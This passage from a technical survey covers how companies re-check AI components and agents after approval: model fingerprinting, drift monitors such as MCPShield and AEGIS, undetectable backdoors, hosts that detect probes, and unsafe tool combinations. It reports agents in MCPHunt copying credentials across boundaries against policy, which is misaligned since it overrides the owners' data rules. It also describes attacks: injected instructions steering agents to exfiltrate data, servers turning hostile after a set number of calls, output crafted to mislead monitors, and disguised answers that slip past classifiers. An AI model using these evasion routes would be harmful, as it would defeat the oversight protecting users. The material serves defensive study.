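where n is the number of stored samples and t is a scale, set to 4. The distance dᵢ from the new sample to stored sample i takes account of how the numbers normally vary together, as in AgentAssay, and LIDAR first moves each stored sample most of the way towards its model's average. A stored sample with d² = 8 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one with d² = 80 adds almost nothing. LIDAR picks the model with the highest score.

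#### Known and unknown models

Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families in the OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent frameworks. When LIDAR had a baseline for every model, it identified the right one in 91.39% to 98.89% of samples, compared with 66.67% to 81.25% for the best earlier method, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing. The mini-swe-agent result is the most persuasive because the team chose LIDAR's features and settings using only the other two frameworks.

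A harder test divided the models into three groups: 16 were registered, four were used to train a detector that can reject a sample as unknown, and four appeared only in the final test.

| Framework | Correct model named, all 24 registered | Registered models named and accepted | Unregistered models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
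| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of registered samples that LIDAR accepts and names correctly and the share of unregistered samples that it rejects. For OpenHands this is (70.83 + 88.33) / 2 = 79.58%. Balanced accuracy is a better guide for a customer than the first column, because a dishonest provider can substitute a model outside the customer's library. LIDAR rejected or misnamed between 24% and 29% of samples from genuine, registered models. The unregistered test models came from families already in the library, which makes the test realistic, but there were only four of them.

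#### A baseline for each framework

LIDAR needs a separate baseline for each framework because the framework influences what the model does. One framework might offer a tool for editing files, while another leaves the model to edit them with typed commands. Frameworks may also report a failed test differently, and the model reacts to the report it receives. LIDAR translates the actions into common categories, such as inspecting or editing a file, but the model can still behave differently in each framework.

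A company that enrolled a model in OpenCode should therefore not use that baseline for OpenHands. Checking the baseline after a major update to the same framework would also be sensible, since the experiments used fixed versions. Wang and colleagues have not tested LIDAR on services that hide their framework from the customer.

#### Evidence about behaviour, not weights

LIDAR returns one of three verdicts: the sample supports the provider's claim, contradicts it, or matches no registered model well enough. Wang and colleagues call these verdicts "behavioral evidence" rather than attestation of the remote model's weights. The developer's computer can reliably record that an agent edited a file and then ran a test, but this record does not prove which weights produced those decisions, because another model might make the same ones.

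The team tested some simple disguises on six models. When the provider instructed the model to hide its identity, LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. Rewording the final reply did not change accuracy in either agent. The team did not test a substitute trained to imitate the way the advertised model carries out tasks, or a provider that recognises the six tasks and sends them to the genuine model. LIDAR also assumes that one model does all the work, so an agent that plans with one model and edits with another could produce a misleading match.

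## Re-checking a component after admission

A company that approves a component in January and still uses it in December needs to compare it with the baseline more than once. It must decide when to repeat the check, what to observe, how large a difference should raise an alarm, what to do after an alarm, and who may replace the old baseline.

### When to check

The simplest trigger for a re-check is a change that the company's own software can detect, such as a new version number, a different file hash or a reworded tool definition. Without such a trigger, one approval can last indefinitely. Check Point Research found this flaw in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and reported it to the developers in July 2025. The flaw affected versions 1.2.4 and below, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of software flaws. Cursor asked users to approve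 a tool server's configuration only once, so anyone who could edit the configuration file in a shared project could replace the approved command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Comparing the file's hash with the approved one each time Cursor started would have detected the change.

A component's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and recorded their responses, then pinned the servers' versions and repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. Pinning a server's version does not necessarily fix the packages the server depends on or the online services it calls, which may explain some of the changes. The count includes harmless changes, but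 a company that re-checked only new versions would have missed all seven.

Scheduled re-checks cover changes that no trigger detects. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 89 days of changes to the public MCP registry. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, but re-checking only the 5% with the most past changes would have caught just 26% to 29% of the existing servers that changed next. It would also have missed every new server, and servers changed about three times as often in their first week as in their tenth.

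Bharti recommends re-checking a description as soon as its hash changes and also sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. With about 19,000 entries, changed descriptions would trigger about 39 checks a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 a day and a monthly sweep about 630. These figures are for checking short registry texts, and the study did not observe what the servers did. A company that wants to test behaviour would need to run live probes, which take more resources than reading a description.

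A baseline can also become outdated even when the component stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to present conditions. For example, a trading agent's test results from a calm market remain valid during a crash but no longer justify letting it trade on its own. The same applies to a skill's baseline when the agent moves to a new language model.

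### What to observe

Scheduled probes often run against a live service, so they must not book flights or delete files. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a skill marketplace whose software tests web services every six hours using only requests that read data. It flags a service for a new review if a field in the reply has disappeared or changed type. This check takes little compute and rarely flags ordinary changes in content, but it would miss an incorrect temperature in a correctly formatted forecast.

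Chen and colleagues compare the content too. Their method removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and compares the rest with the stored reply. Each check uses a random, secret selection from a larger bank of probes. In one test with altered tools whose changes the bank could reveal, checks using 32 probes and an exact comparison missed only 0.6% of the tools.

### How the interval limits exposure

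Suppose the company runs the weather package on its own machine, and the package reads its settings from the supplier's website. The supplier then changes the settings so that the package also sends each user's location to an advertiser. The package's files stay the same, so the company relies on scheduled checks of the package's outgoing connections to detect the change.

If the company checks every T days and each check is certain to reveal the leak, the leak lasts at most T days plus the response time. If the change is equally likely to occur at any moment, the leak lasts an average of T/2 days plus the response time. At ten requests an hour, a weekly check limits the leak to 1,680 locations before detection, and a daily check limits it to 240.

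A check that detects the leak only with probability p gives no firm upper limit. If the checks are independent, the average time to detection is

T(1/p − ½).

If each weekly check has a 50% chance of detecting a leak, the checks take 10.5 days on average to find it, compared with 3.5 days if every check is perfect. Improving an unreliable check can therefore help as much as running it more often.

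### How false alarms accumulate

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags an unchanged component with probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

The table uses α = 1%, which sounds low, and a company with 50 components.

| Interval | Most locations leaked before a perfect check | Chance of a false alarm per component in a year | Expected false alarms a year, 50 components |
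|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1,680 | 41% | 26 |
| Daily | 240 | 97% | About 183 |
| Hourly | 10 | Almost 100% | 4,380 |

With hourly checks, staff would face twelve false alarms a day and would probably start to ignore them. To keep each component's yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% with daily checks, the company would have to lower α to about 0.014%, which would make the check miss more real changes.

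As with tests of hosted models, repeating the check after an alarm helps filter out alarms caused by random variation, but not those caused by a lasting difference, such as a new date format. The betting method that Chettupalli and Dingari use to admit skills could also be adapted to limit the chance of a false alarm over any number of checks, though it would probably take longer to detect a real change.

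### Responding to an alarm

The response can depend on the evidence. An unexplained second outgoing address justifies suspending the weather package at once, while a reworded reply might only justify a closer look. A company also needs a rule for servers that do not answer. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how MCP servers change, found that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it leaves the company with no current evidence that the server behaves as before.

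Suspending a component may not stop actions that it or the agent has already queued. Shajari's solution numbers each state of an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent places an order under number 41, and new evidence then reduces its trading limit and advances the number to 42. The software that submits orders rejects the outdated order, and the agent has to request permission again. Permissions can expand again when new evidence supports it. The software rejected outdated orders in Shajari's test with a simulated broker, but Shajari did not test it in a live system.

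#### Who may approve a new baseline

The supplier should not be able to approve its own change, and neither should the agent that uses the component. Under Metere's rules for skills, an agent that wants to edit a skill has to ask a person. The log records the decision and the skill's hash before and after the edit.

Human approval takes time, however. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, a service that turns records of an agent's successful work into skills. By default, Zep automatically approves new versions that pass its checks, so the agent can use them on its next run. Operators can require an authenticated person to approve every skill that uses certain tools. A company could divide baseline approvals the same way, approving baselines automatically for a tool that only reads public forecasts and requiring human approval for one that sends email or deletes files. After an alarm,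 though, automatic approval would defeat the purpose of the re-check.

### MCPShield: checks before, during and after use

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, combine probing, monitoring and periodic re-checks for tool servers that run on the user's own machine. They published the system in February 2026. It works in three stages:

1. Before use, a language model reads each tool's description and invents test requests that contain no real user data, four per tool by default. The model then judges whether each reply fits the description. MCPShield rejects the server if more than half of the replies fail, and otherwise the model makes an overall judgement.
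2. During use, the server runs in a sandbox that limits the files and internet addresses it can reach. MCPShield blocks forbidden actions and records the rest, and the model looks for anything suspicious in the record.
3. After the first five calls, which form the baseline, MCPShield compares recent calls with them after every third call. The model scores the drift from 1 to 5, and the rejection threshold is 4.

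The instructions for the drift score tell the model that change alone is not malicious and that it should give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. A new internet address can therefore be acceptable for a weather tool that has switched data providers. This avoids many of the alarms that a fixed rule would raise, but it makes the result depend on the model's judgement.

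Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with six language models and 76 malicious servers in six groups. The system raised the average share of attacks that failed from 10.05% to 95.30%. The team had switched off the drift check for five of the groups, so it contributed only to the results for the remaining group, which consisted of 16 cases in which a server behaved normally at first and turned malicious between the fifth and fifteenth call.

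| Language model | Caught before use | Caught during use | Caught by drift check | Total | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
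| Qwen3 235B | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 92.2% | 29.4% |

The sandbox stage caught the most servers on average. The drift check received only those that had passed the first two stages, and caught about 88% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 and 45% with Kimi K2. With only 16 cases, these differences are uncertain.

The detections before use are puzzling, since the servers were supposed to behave normally at that point. Perhaps the test requests counted towards the calls that triggered the change, or the model rejected some servers for unrelated reasons. If so, part of the total does not reflect detected drift.

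The last column of the table also weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that MCPShield avoids false positives. With Qwen3, MCPShield rejected more than a quarter of the harmless servers. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 17 harmless servers, so each error had a large effect on the rate.

The evidence the model uses for the drift score also includes up to 800 characters of the server's output, which a malicious server could use to mislead the model into finding nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested attacks designed to mislead the monitor, and MCPShield stopped them all, but the drift check was switched off in those tests.

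#### A harder set of delayed attacks

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of server, which is honest for its first N calls and hostile afterwards. Its defence, SHIELD, also learns a baseline from the honest period. SHIELD reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, so most of the attacks that worked without it still worked.

The two systems faced different attacks, but SHIELD probably did worse because it inspects the server's replies, whereas MCPShield's most productive stage observed files and connections on the machine. Some of the attacks against SHIELD kept the reply's format and changed only its meaning, for example from "in stock" to "out of stock". A legitimate reply can change in the same way when a shop sells its last item.

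### AEGIS: comparing an agent with its task

AEGIS checks an agent every second against the limits of its task instead of a recording of earlier behaviour. Li, Niu and colleagues designed it for scientific computing clusters, where many users share processors and storage (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). An agent there might read a data file containing an attacker's hidden instructions, then send private research data to the provider of its language model over an encrypted connection it is allowed to use. Its identity and passwords would be valid throughout.

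Before the agent starts, AEGIS creates a profile of the files, internet addresses, programs and amounts of data that the task requires. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number on the cluster.

A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. It does not decrypt the agent's messages. Every second, the software signs a report and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the actions with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

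#### Detection time and overhead

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on a real machine, and AEGIS detected every one. The median detection delay was about half the reporting interval: 50 milliseconds with reports every 100 milliseconds, 0.5 seconds with reports every second, and 5 seconds with reports every ten. They started each attack halfway through an interval, so an attack that began just after a report would take about twice as long to detect.

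The agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time they were detected. These amounts were small because the test payloads were small, and an attacker could steal more. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an agent could send 125 megabytes in one second.

At the one-second interval, the verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. The probe added more overhead. In tests that did nothing but open or read files, it made opening take 24% longer and reading 28% longer. Ordinary programs spend only part of their time on such operations, and in simulations of mixed work the total overhead was 1.1% for ten agents and 4.0% for 500.

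AEGIS raised no alarms during six harmless workflows containing 42 actions. That is a small sample, and the result also depends on how well each profile fits its task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that any action that falls within a gap in a profile is allowed. In simulations, AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks without its optional search for known attack phrases, which is off by default.

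#### An attack spread over two agents

In one of the four attacks, an agent copied data to a shared folder, and another agent read it and sent it out. Each agent could appear to be doing its own job, since one only wrote a file and the other only read a file and contacted its language model. The verifier therefore records all agents' file access. It raises an alarm if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time, unless their profiles allow them to share data.

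When Li and colleagues removed the comparison between agents in a simulation, AEGIS missed the attack. But in the test on the real machine, the attack also broke a rule about forbidden files, so checking each agent individually would also have raised an alarm. The comparison is needed only when each agent stays within its own profile.

### Drift without a broken rule

An agent can also change gradually while each of its actions remains permitted. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, gives a theorem about this case. Let A₀ be the set of action sequences that fit the pattern established at admission. For a sequence τ, let g(τ) be 1 if any action breaks a rule and 0 if none does. The theorem assumes that:

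- the rules judge each action separately and do not refer to A₀;
- at least one sequence fits the admission pattern and at least one does not.

It concludes that no function f satisfies f(g(τ)) = 1 exactly when τ belongs to A₀. This means a record that shows only whether an agent broke a rule is not enough to determine whether the agent still behaves as it did at admission.

The proof compares two sequences that break no rule, one inside A₀ and one outside it. Both have g = 0, so any function of g gives the same answer for both. The proof works only if some sequence obeys the rules but departs from the admission pattern, a condition the formal statement omits. If "admissible" meant "breaks no rule", g would identify A₀ perfectly.

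With that condition, the theorem holds, but only for the yes-or-no record of violations. A monitor that records the actions themselves can detect the change. Fernandez's claim that every practical enforcement system known to him judges actions separately is too broad. AEGIS, for example, adds up the data an agent sends and compares the actions of different agents.

#### The 300-step simulation

Fernandez's own monitor stores a summary of the agent's first 50 actions and never updates it. It then calculates a deviation score,

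D = 0.40 J + 0.35 R + 0.25 L,

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the present and original shares of each tool, the measure that Bruckner used for models' answers. R is the average risk rating of the tools in use. L measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the depth of delegation (how many times agents hand a task on) has moved from its original level.

The simulated agent chose among six tools. In one scenario, the share of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15% after step 50, while the share of tools for writing and sending rose from 20% to 75%. At the end, J was 0.243, R was 0.347 and L was about zero, so D was 0.40 × 0.243 + 0.35 × 0.347 ≈ 0.22. Fernandez compared this score with a detector whose baseline moved with the agent's recent history.

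| What changed | Rule violations in 300 steps | Step at which D reached 0.20 | Final D, fixed baseline | Peak score, moving baseline | Final score, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 0 | 256 | 0.217 | 0.388 | 0.270 |
| Depth of delegation | 0 | 130 | 0.389 | 0.227 | 0.201 |
| Tools, after a simulated change of instructions | 0 | 258 | 0.213 | 0.334 | 0.295 |

The simulation's design guaranteed that no violations would occur. The six tools the agent could choose from did not include the two forbidden ones, and delegation never went deeper than five levels, while the limit was ten. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but does not show how often real agents drift without breaking a rule.

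Detection was also slow. In the first scenario, D reached the threshold only after about four-fifths of the shift had occurred. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning, but all three scenarios contained drift, so they cannot show how many false alarms it would cause.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A moving baseline can absorb harmful change. In Fernandez's first scenario, the moving detector's score peaked at step 261 and then fell from 0.388 to 0.270 by the end, because the agent's new behaviour had become part of the history used for comparison. This final score was still higher than the fixed monitor's 0.217, but the two use different scales, so comparing them does not show which would have given the better warning. Fernandez expects the moving detector's score to approach zero over a longer run, which seems likely if the agent settles into its new behaviour.

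Suppose the weather component sends an average of 1 kilobyte per request, and the company tolerates an increase of 10% between monthly checks. If each accepted measurement becomes the next baseline, the average can grow to 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 kilobytes in a year without an alarm, and the extra data could easily include users' personal data. With a fixed baseline, an alarm would be raised once the average passed 1.1 kilobytes, which could happen in the second month.

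But a fixed baseline also triggers alarms about improvements. If the supplier adds air-quality data to the forecast, every later check will report the same difference until someone approves it. Such updates are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that 32.5% of the tools in servers' initial versions had changed by the latest versions, and another 22.1% were gone. A company that never updated its baselines would soon receive more alarms about old, harmless changes than about new changes.

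A reasonable compromise is to keep each baseline fixed until an authorised reviewer approves a replacement, and to store the original. Routine checks can then use the latest approved baseline, so an approved improvement stops raising alarms. Before each new approval, the reviewer can compare the component with the original baseline. If the amount of data sent by the weather component had grown by 10% a month for seven months, the reviewer would see that it had almost doubled since January and could ask the supplier why.

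## Behaviour that the tests do not reach

A re-check tests only some of the inputs for which the company relies on the component. Suppose the company re-checks a weather server each week by requesting forecasts for forty cities, and the supplier changes the server to give false forecasts only for Oslo. If Oslo is not among the forty, every reply matches the baseline and the server passes. Forty matching replies are good evidence about other cities only if the company picked the forty at random and the supplier could not predict its choice.

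### What a clean result is worth

Suppose harmful behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, and the checker draws n test inputs independently from the same inputs. Each test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 requests, the probability that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, or about 90%. A service that handles a million requests a day would still produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

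| Harmful fraction of inputs | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |

The number of tests needed is roughly 3/p, so behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes from the first row that AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, is already large enough to test for behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

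The same formula shows how much harmful behaviour is still possible after a clean result. If a component makes no errors in 100 tests, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is the p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 2.95%. For n tests without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n, so it is much higher when there are fewer tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes an evaluation with no false signals on 20 control components, which still allowed a true rate of up to 13.9%.

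These limits hold only if the tests are independent. A thousand requests for the Paris forecast, for example, mostly test how the component handles Paris. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers' published results count attempts in different ways. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula, and a limit cannot be calculated from a reported rate of 0% without the number of trials.

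The fraction p also depends on where the test inputs come from. The malicious LiteLLM release passed Preflight's check as a client but failed it as a proxy server, because only the proxy ran the harmful code. For the client, p was zero, so more tests of the client would not have found the code.

A company can improve its coverage by using new probes in each round of testing. Suppose a component always gives the same answer to the same input and misbehaves on one input in 10,000. If the company repeats the same 1,000 probes every week, the chance of missing the misbehaviour is still 90% after a year. If it uses 1,000 new probes each week, it runs 52,000 different tests in a year and the chance falls to 0.6%. But to have baseline answers for comparison, it must either record all 52,000 at registration or keep a trusted copy of the component.

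### Backdoors that efficient testing cannot find

Random tests work less well against a backdoor, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot feasibly be found by testing. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The model is accurate, but anyone with the company's secret key can get an application approved by changing it slightly.

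The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can distinguish from the honest one by querying the model. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The tester does not have the key and cannot inspect the model's weights.

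The result applies to behavioural baselines because even a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find an input on which their answers differ. If the bank records a baseline from the original in January and the supplier substitutes the backdoored version in February, the new model will still match the baseline on every probe that the bank could feasibly find. A hash of the weights would expose the substitution if the bank had access to the file.

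The theorem covers supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, but not the long conversations or tool calls of an AI agent. It shows that such backdoors can exist, but not that real attackers use them. Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is too broad, since a clumsy backdoor may be easy to find.

#### Later replies

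The 2022 paper also gives backdoors that stay hidden even from an efficient tester who can read every weight, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and under stronger assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a restricted class of deep networks. Models with its backdoors are so close statistically to models without them that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Networks in this class must have, among other things, a first layer of random weights that training never changes, so the result does not cover ordinary language models.

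A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. Suppose a user wants 31 + 45, with all sums taken modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). The user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 31 + 62 and 45 − 62. The answers are 93 and 83, and the program adds them to get 76, the correct sum. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 31 + 45 gains little, because the user never requests that sum directly.

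This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user split one question into random ones. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. The method needs only query access, so it suits hosted models, but nobody knows how to split a request for legal advice this way. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

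*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor, which the attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples, cannot have this protection. If training can teach the model the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. In experiments on four language models, the defender could recover the trigger rules that the attacker could install. The attacker could not install a rule that was too hard to recover.

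This result does not cover the 2022 backdoors because they do not depend on poisoned labels. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that does not suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have them. Reconstructing a trigger rule from such examples is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor.

### When the host recognises a test

The calculations so far assume that a component treats a probe like any other request, but a dishonest host may recognise the probes and use the approved model only to answer them. Probes chosen for their sensitivity to changes in a model can also be easier to recognise, as *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found with image classifiers.

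Checkers can make probes harder to recognise by using ones that look like their ordinary traffic. A company could take past requests from its own agent, remove personal data and record the trusted model's answers. Each of these probes may reveal less about a substitution than a specially designed question, so the company would need more of them.

Paraphrasing the probes stops a host from relying on a list of known questions. But a model may answer "Name a random city" and "Which city comes to mind?" differently even if nobody has replaced it. The checker should therefore record answers to several wordings of each probe at registration and compare each new answer with those recorded for the same wording.

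Unannounced timing helps too, because a fixed schedule leaves known gaps between checks. Suppose the company's software starts a check in any given hour with probability 1/168. It still runs one check a week on average, but the time of the last check doesn't help anyone predict the next. But for a change that isn't timed to avoid the checks, the average wait until the next check rises from 3.5 days to about a week, and in 13% of cases the wait is longer than two weeks.

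If the host cannot distinguish probes from customers' requests, it can cheat only by diverting some of both to a substitute model, and the coverage formula applies again. If it diverts a tenth of all requests at random, the chance that 50 probes all reach the genuine model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. When a probe does reach the substitute, the checker still has to recognise the substitute from its answers.

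#### Public and private probes

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose combining public probes with a private set, as Moonshot does, and replacing the private set over time. If a host has adapted to the public probes, its answers to them will stay the same while its answers to the private ones change. They also advise checkers to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the private probes blend in with normal traffic.

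For example, a host might depart from the baseline on 2 of 100 public probes and 20 of 100 private ones. That gap would be suspicious if a trusted deployment departed from the baseline equally often on both sets. Without that comparison, the gap might exist because the model's answers vary more on the private questions.

A host can store Moonshot's private requests after the first test, but a stored copy is of little value if the checker rotates the requests, retiring each after one use. Outsiders cannot verify a result based on secret requests. A checker could reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the private set before the test and the requests themselves after retiring them.

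The checker also has to allow for routine changes at an honest host. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI's service between March and May 2026, using six model names. Each response carried an identifier that OpenAI says represents the configuration behind it. There were at least 37 different identifiers for every name, and 223 for one of them. Developers often treat names that include a release date as fixed versions, but three of the four such names had between 77 and 163 identifiers each. A stable name is therefore weak evidence of a stable service. OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers, so these changes do not show that the models' behaviour changed.

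Ristea and Mavroudis have not tested their two-set scheme. They accept that probes cannot prove a model's identity if the host has tuned its service to pass them, and recommend hardware evidence for decisions where the host has a reason to conceal a change.

### Safe components that are unsafe together

Kurtz and Krawiecka's warning about combinations of harmless tools applies even if each tool passes every test. An agent can use a file reader and a message sender to send a file of passwords to a stranger while both tools match their baselines exactly. In this pattern, the output of a document or email tool goes to a messaging tool without any check on the content or destination. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists it among the common mistakes of tool developers.

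Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version. Let cl(A) be everything that a system can do, directly or indirectly, with a set of capabilities A. Let r be reading private files, s sending messages and f the forbidden leak, which requires both r and s. Then

cl({r}) = {r}

cl({s}) = {s}

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}.

Neither component can reach f alone, but the pair can, so checking each component separately cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking combinations, acknowledges that security researchers have known about the underlying problem for decades. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, 42.6% contained a step that depended on several earlier ones together. Most such steps may well be harmless, so this figure does not measure how often combinations cause damage.

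Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe combinations directly in *MCPHunt*. They gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks and eight trustworthy tool servers, with no attacker. They planted fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, then searched the agents' later actions for the same strings. Many tasks required only something like a summary or a report, which the agent could produce without copying credentials. In these tasks, the five models moved credentials across a boundary against policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

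A boundary in this study could separate two folders on the same computer, so many of the violations would not have exposed anything to an outsider. The violation rate depended heavily on the data's source and destination. For GPT-5.4 it ranged from 0% to 74.4%, and transfers from a web browser had some of the highest rates. Detailed instructions to the agent lowered the overall rate to as little as 0.3%, but their effect varied by model.

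Tools from one supplier can also cause harm in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 confirmed security flaws that each involved a chain of tools within one MCP server. Running only the last tool in each chain produced the harmful effect in none of the 19 cases. A baseline that covers each tool separately could therefore miss all of these flaws.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and the order of use can matter as well. A company can instead test the assembled agent on its intended tasks, repeat those tests whenever it adds a tool, and forbid the combinations it does not need. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple restriction. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

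- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under this rule, an agent with the file reader and the message sender should not also read web pages written by strangers. Meta designed the rule against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an agent. The rule would not have prevented the violations in *MCPHunt*, where the agents copied credentials without such instructions.

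### When more testing is not enough

A larger budget for probes helps with some of these gaps and makes no difference to others.

| What the tests might miss | Effect of more testing | Other useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour on ordinary inputs | Steady improvement, at about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of detection | Logs from real use |
| Behaviour outside the range of the test inputs | None, unless the checker widens the range | Source code that suggests what else to test |
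| A backdoor of the kind in the 2022 theorem | None for an efficient tester with only query access | A match with trusted weights, or proof of how the supplier trained the model |
| A host that gives probes special treatment | Some, if the added probes look like ordinary requests | Hardware evidence of which software answers customers |
| Misuse of data on the supplier's computer | None, if the replies stay the same | Inspected code, together with hardware evidence that it is running |
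| Harm from a combination of components | Some, if the checker tests the assembled agent | Limits on which tools and data the agent can use together |

Proof of training is the hardest of these to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a supplier could follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers used in training. The proof would have to cover those numbers too, or the customer would have to supply them. This might suit a customer who knows how to train the model and only rents the computers, but it is much harder to arrange if the customer also relies on the supplier to decide how to train it.

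For most companies, a match with trusted weights is more practical. If hardware evidence shows that a host is running the same weights that the company examined in January, nobody has added a backdoor to them since, but a backdoor from the original training would still be there.

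## Filtering outputs at runtime, and how the three approaches compare

A re-check samples a component's behaviour, whereas an output filter examines every response or action that passes through it. It can therefore catch harm that first appears on a real request, even if no probe would have triggered it, as long as the harm is visible in what the filter receives.

### Text filters and action controls

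An output filter checks a response or proposed action using rules or a classifier, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. If an agent proposes to email a file of passwords to a stranger, a rule might block the email because the address is outside the company. A classifier might instead estimate how likely the email is to do harm and block it above a certain score.

Text filters check text for harmful content, such as instructions for making a poison. Action controls restrict whether an agent may run a command, send a file or spend money. If an agent sends out passwords and then tells the user "Your report is ready", a text filter will not flag the message, because its wording is harmless.

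A stricter filter misses less harm but blocks more legitimate output. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) found that the existing text filters it compared flagged between 1.7% and 10.1% of safe responses. One of them, Qwen3Guard, flagged 6.4% on its strict setting and 1.7% on its loose one, but the loose setting lowered its F1 score from 73.9% to 64.1%.

### Anthropic's text classifiers

Anthropic filters Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. Attackers got around it by asking the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer system,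 which judges the output together with the prompt.

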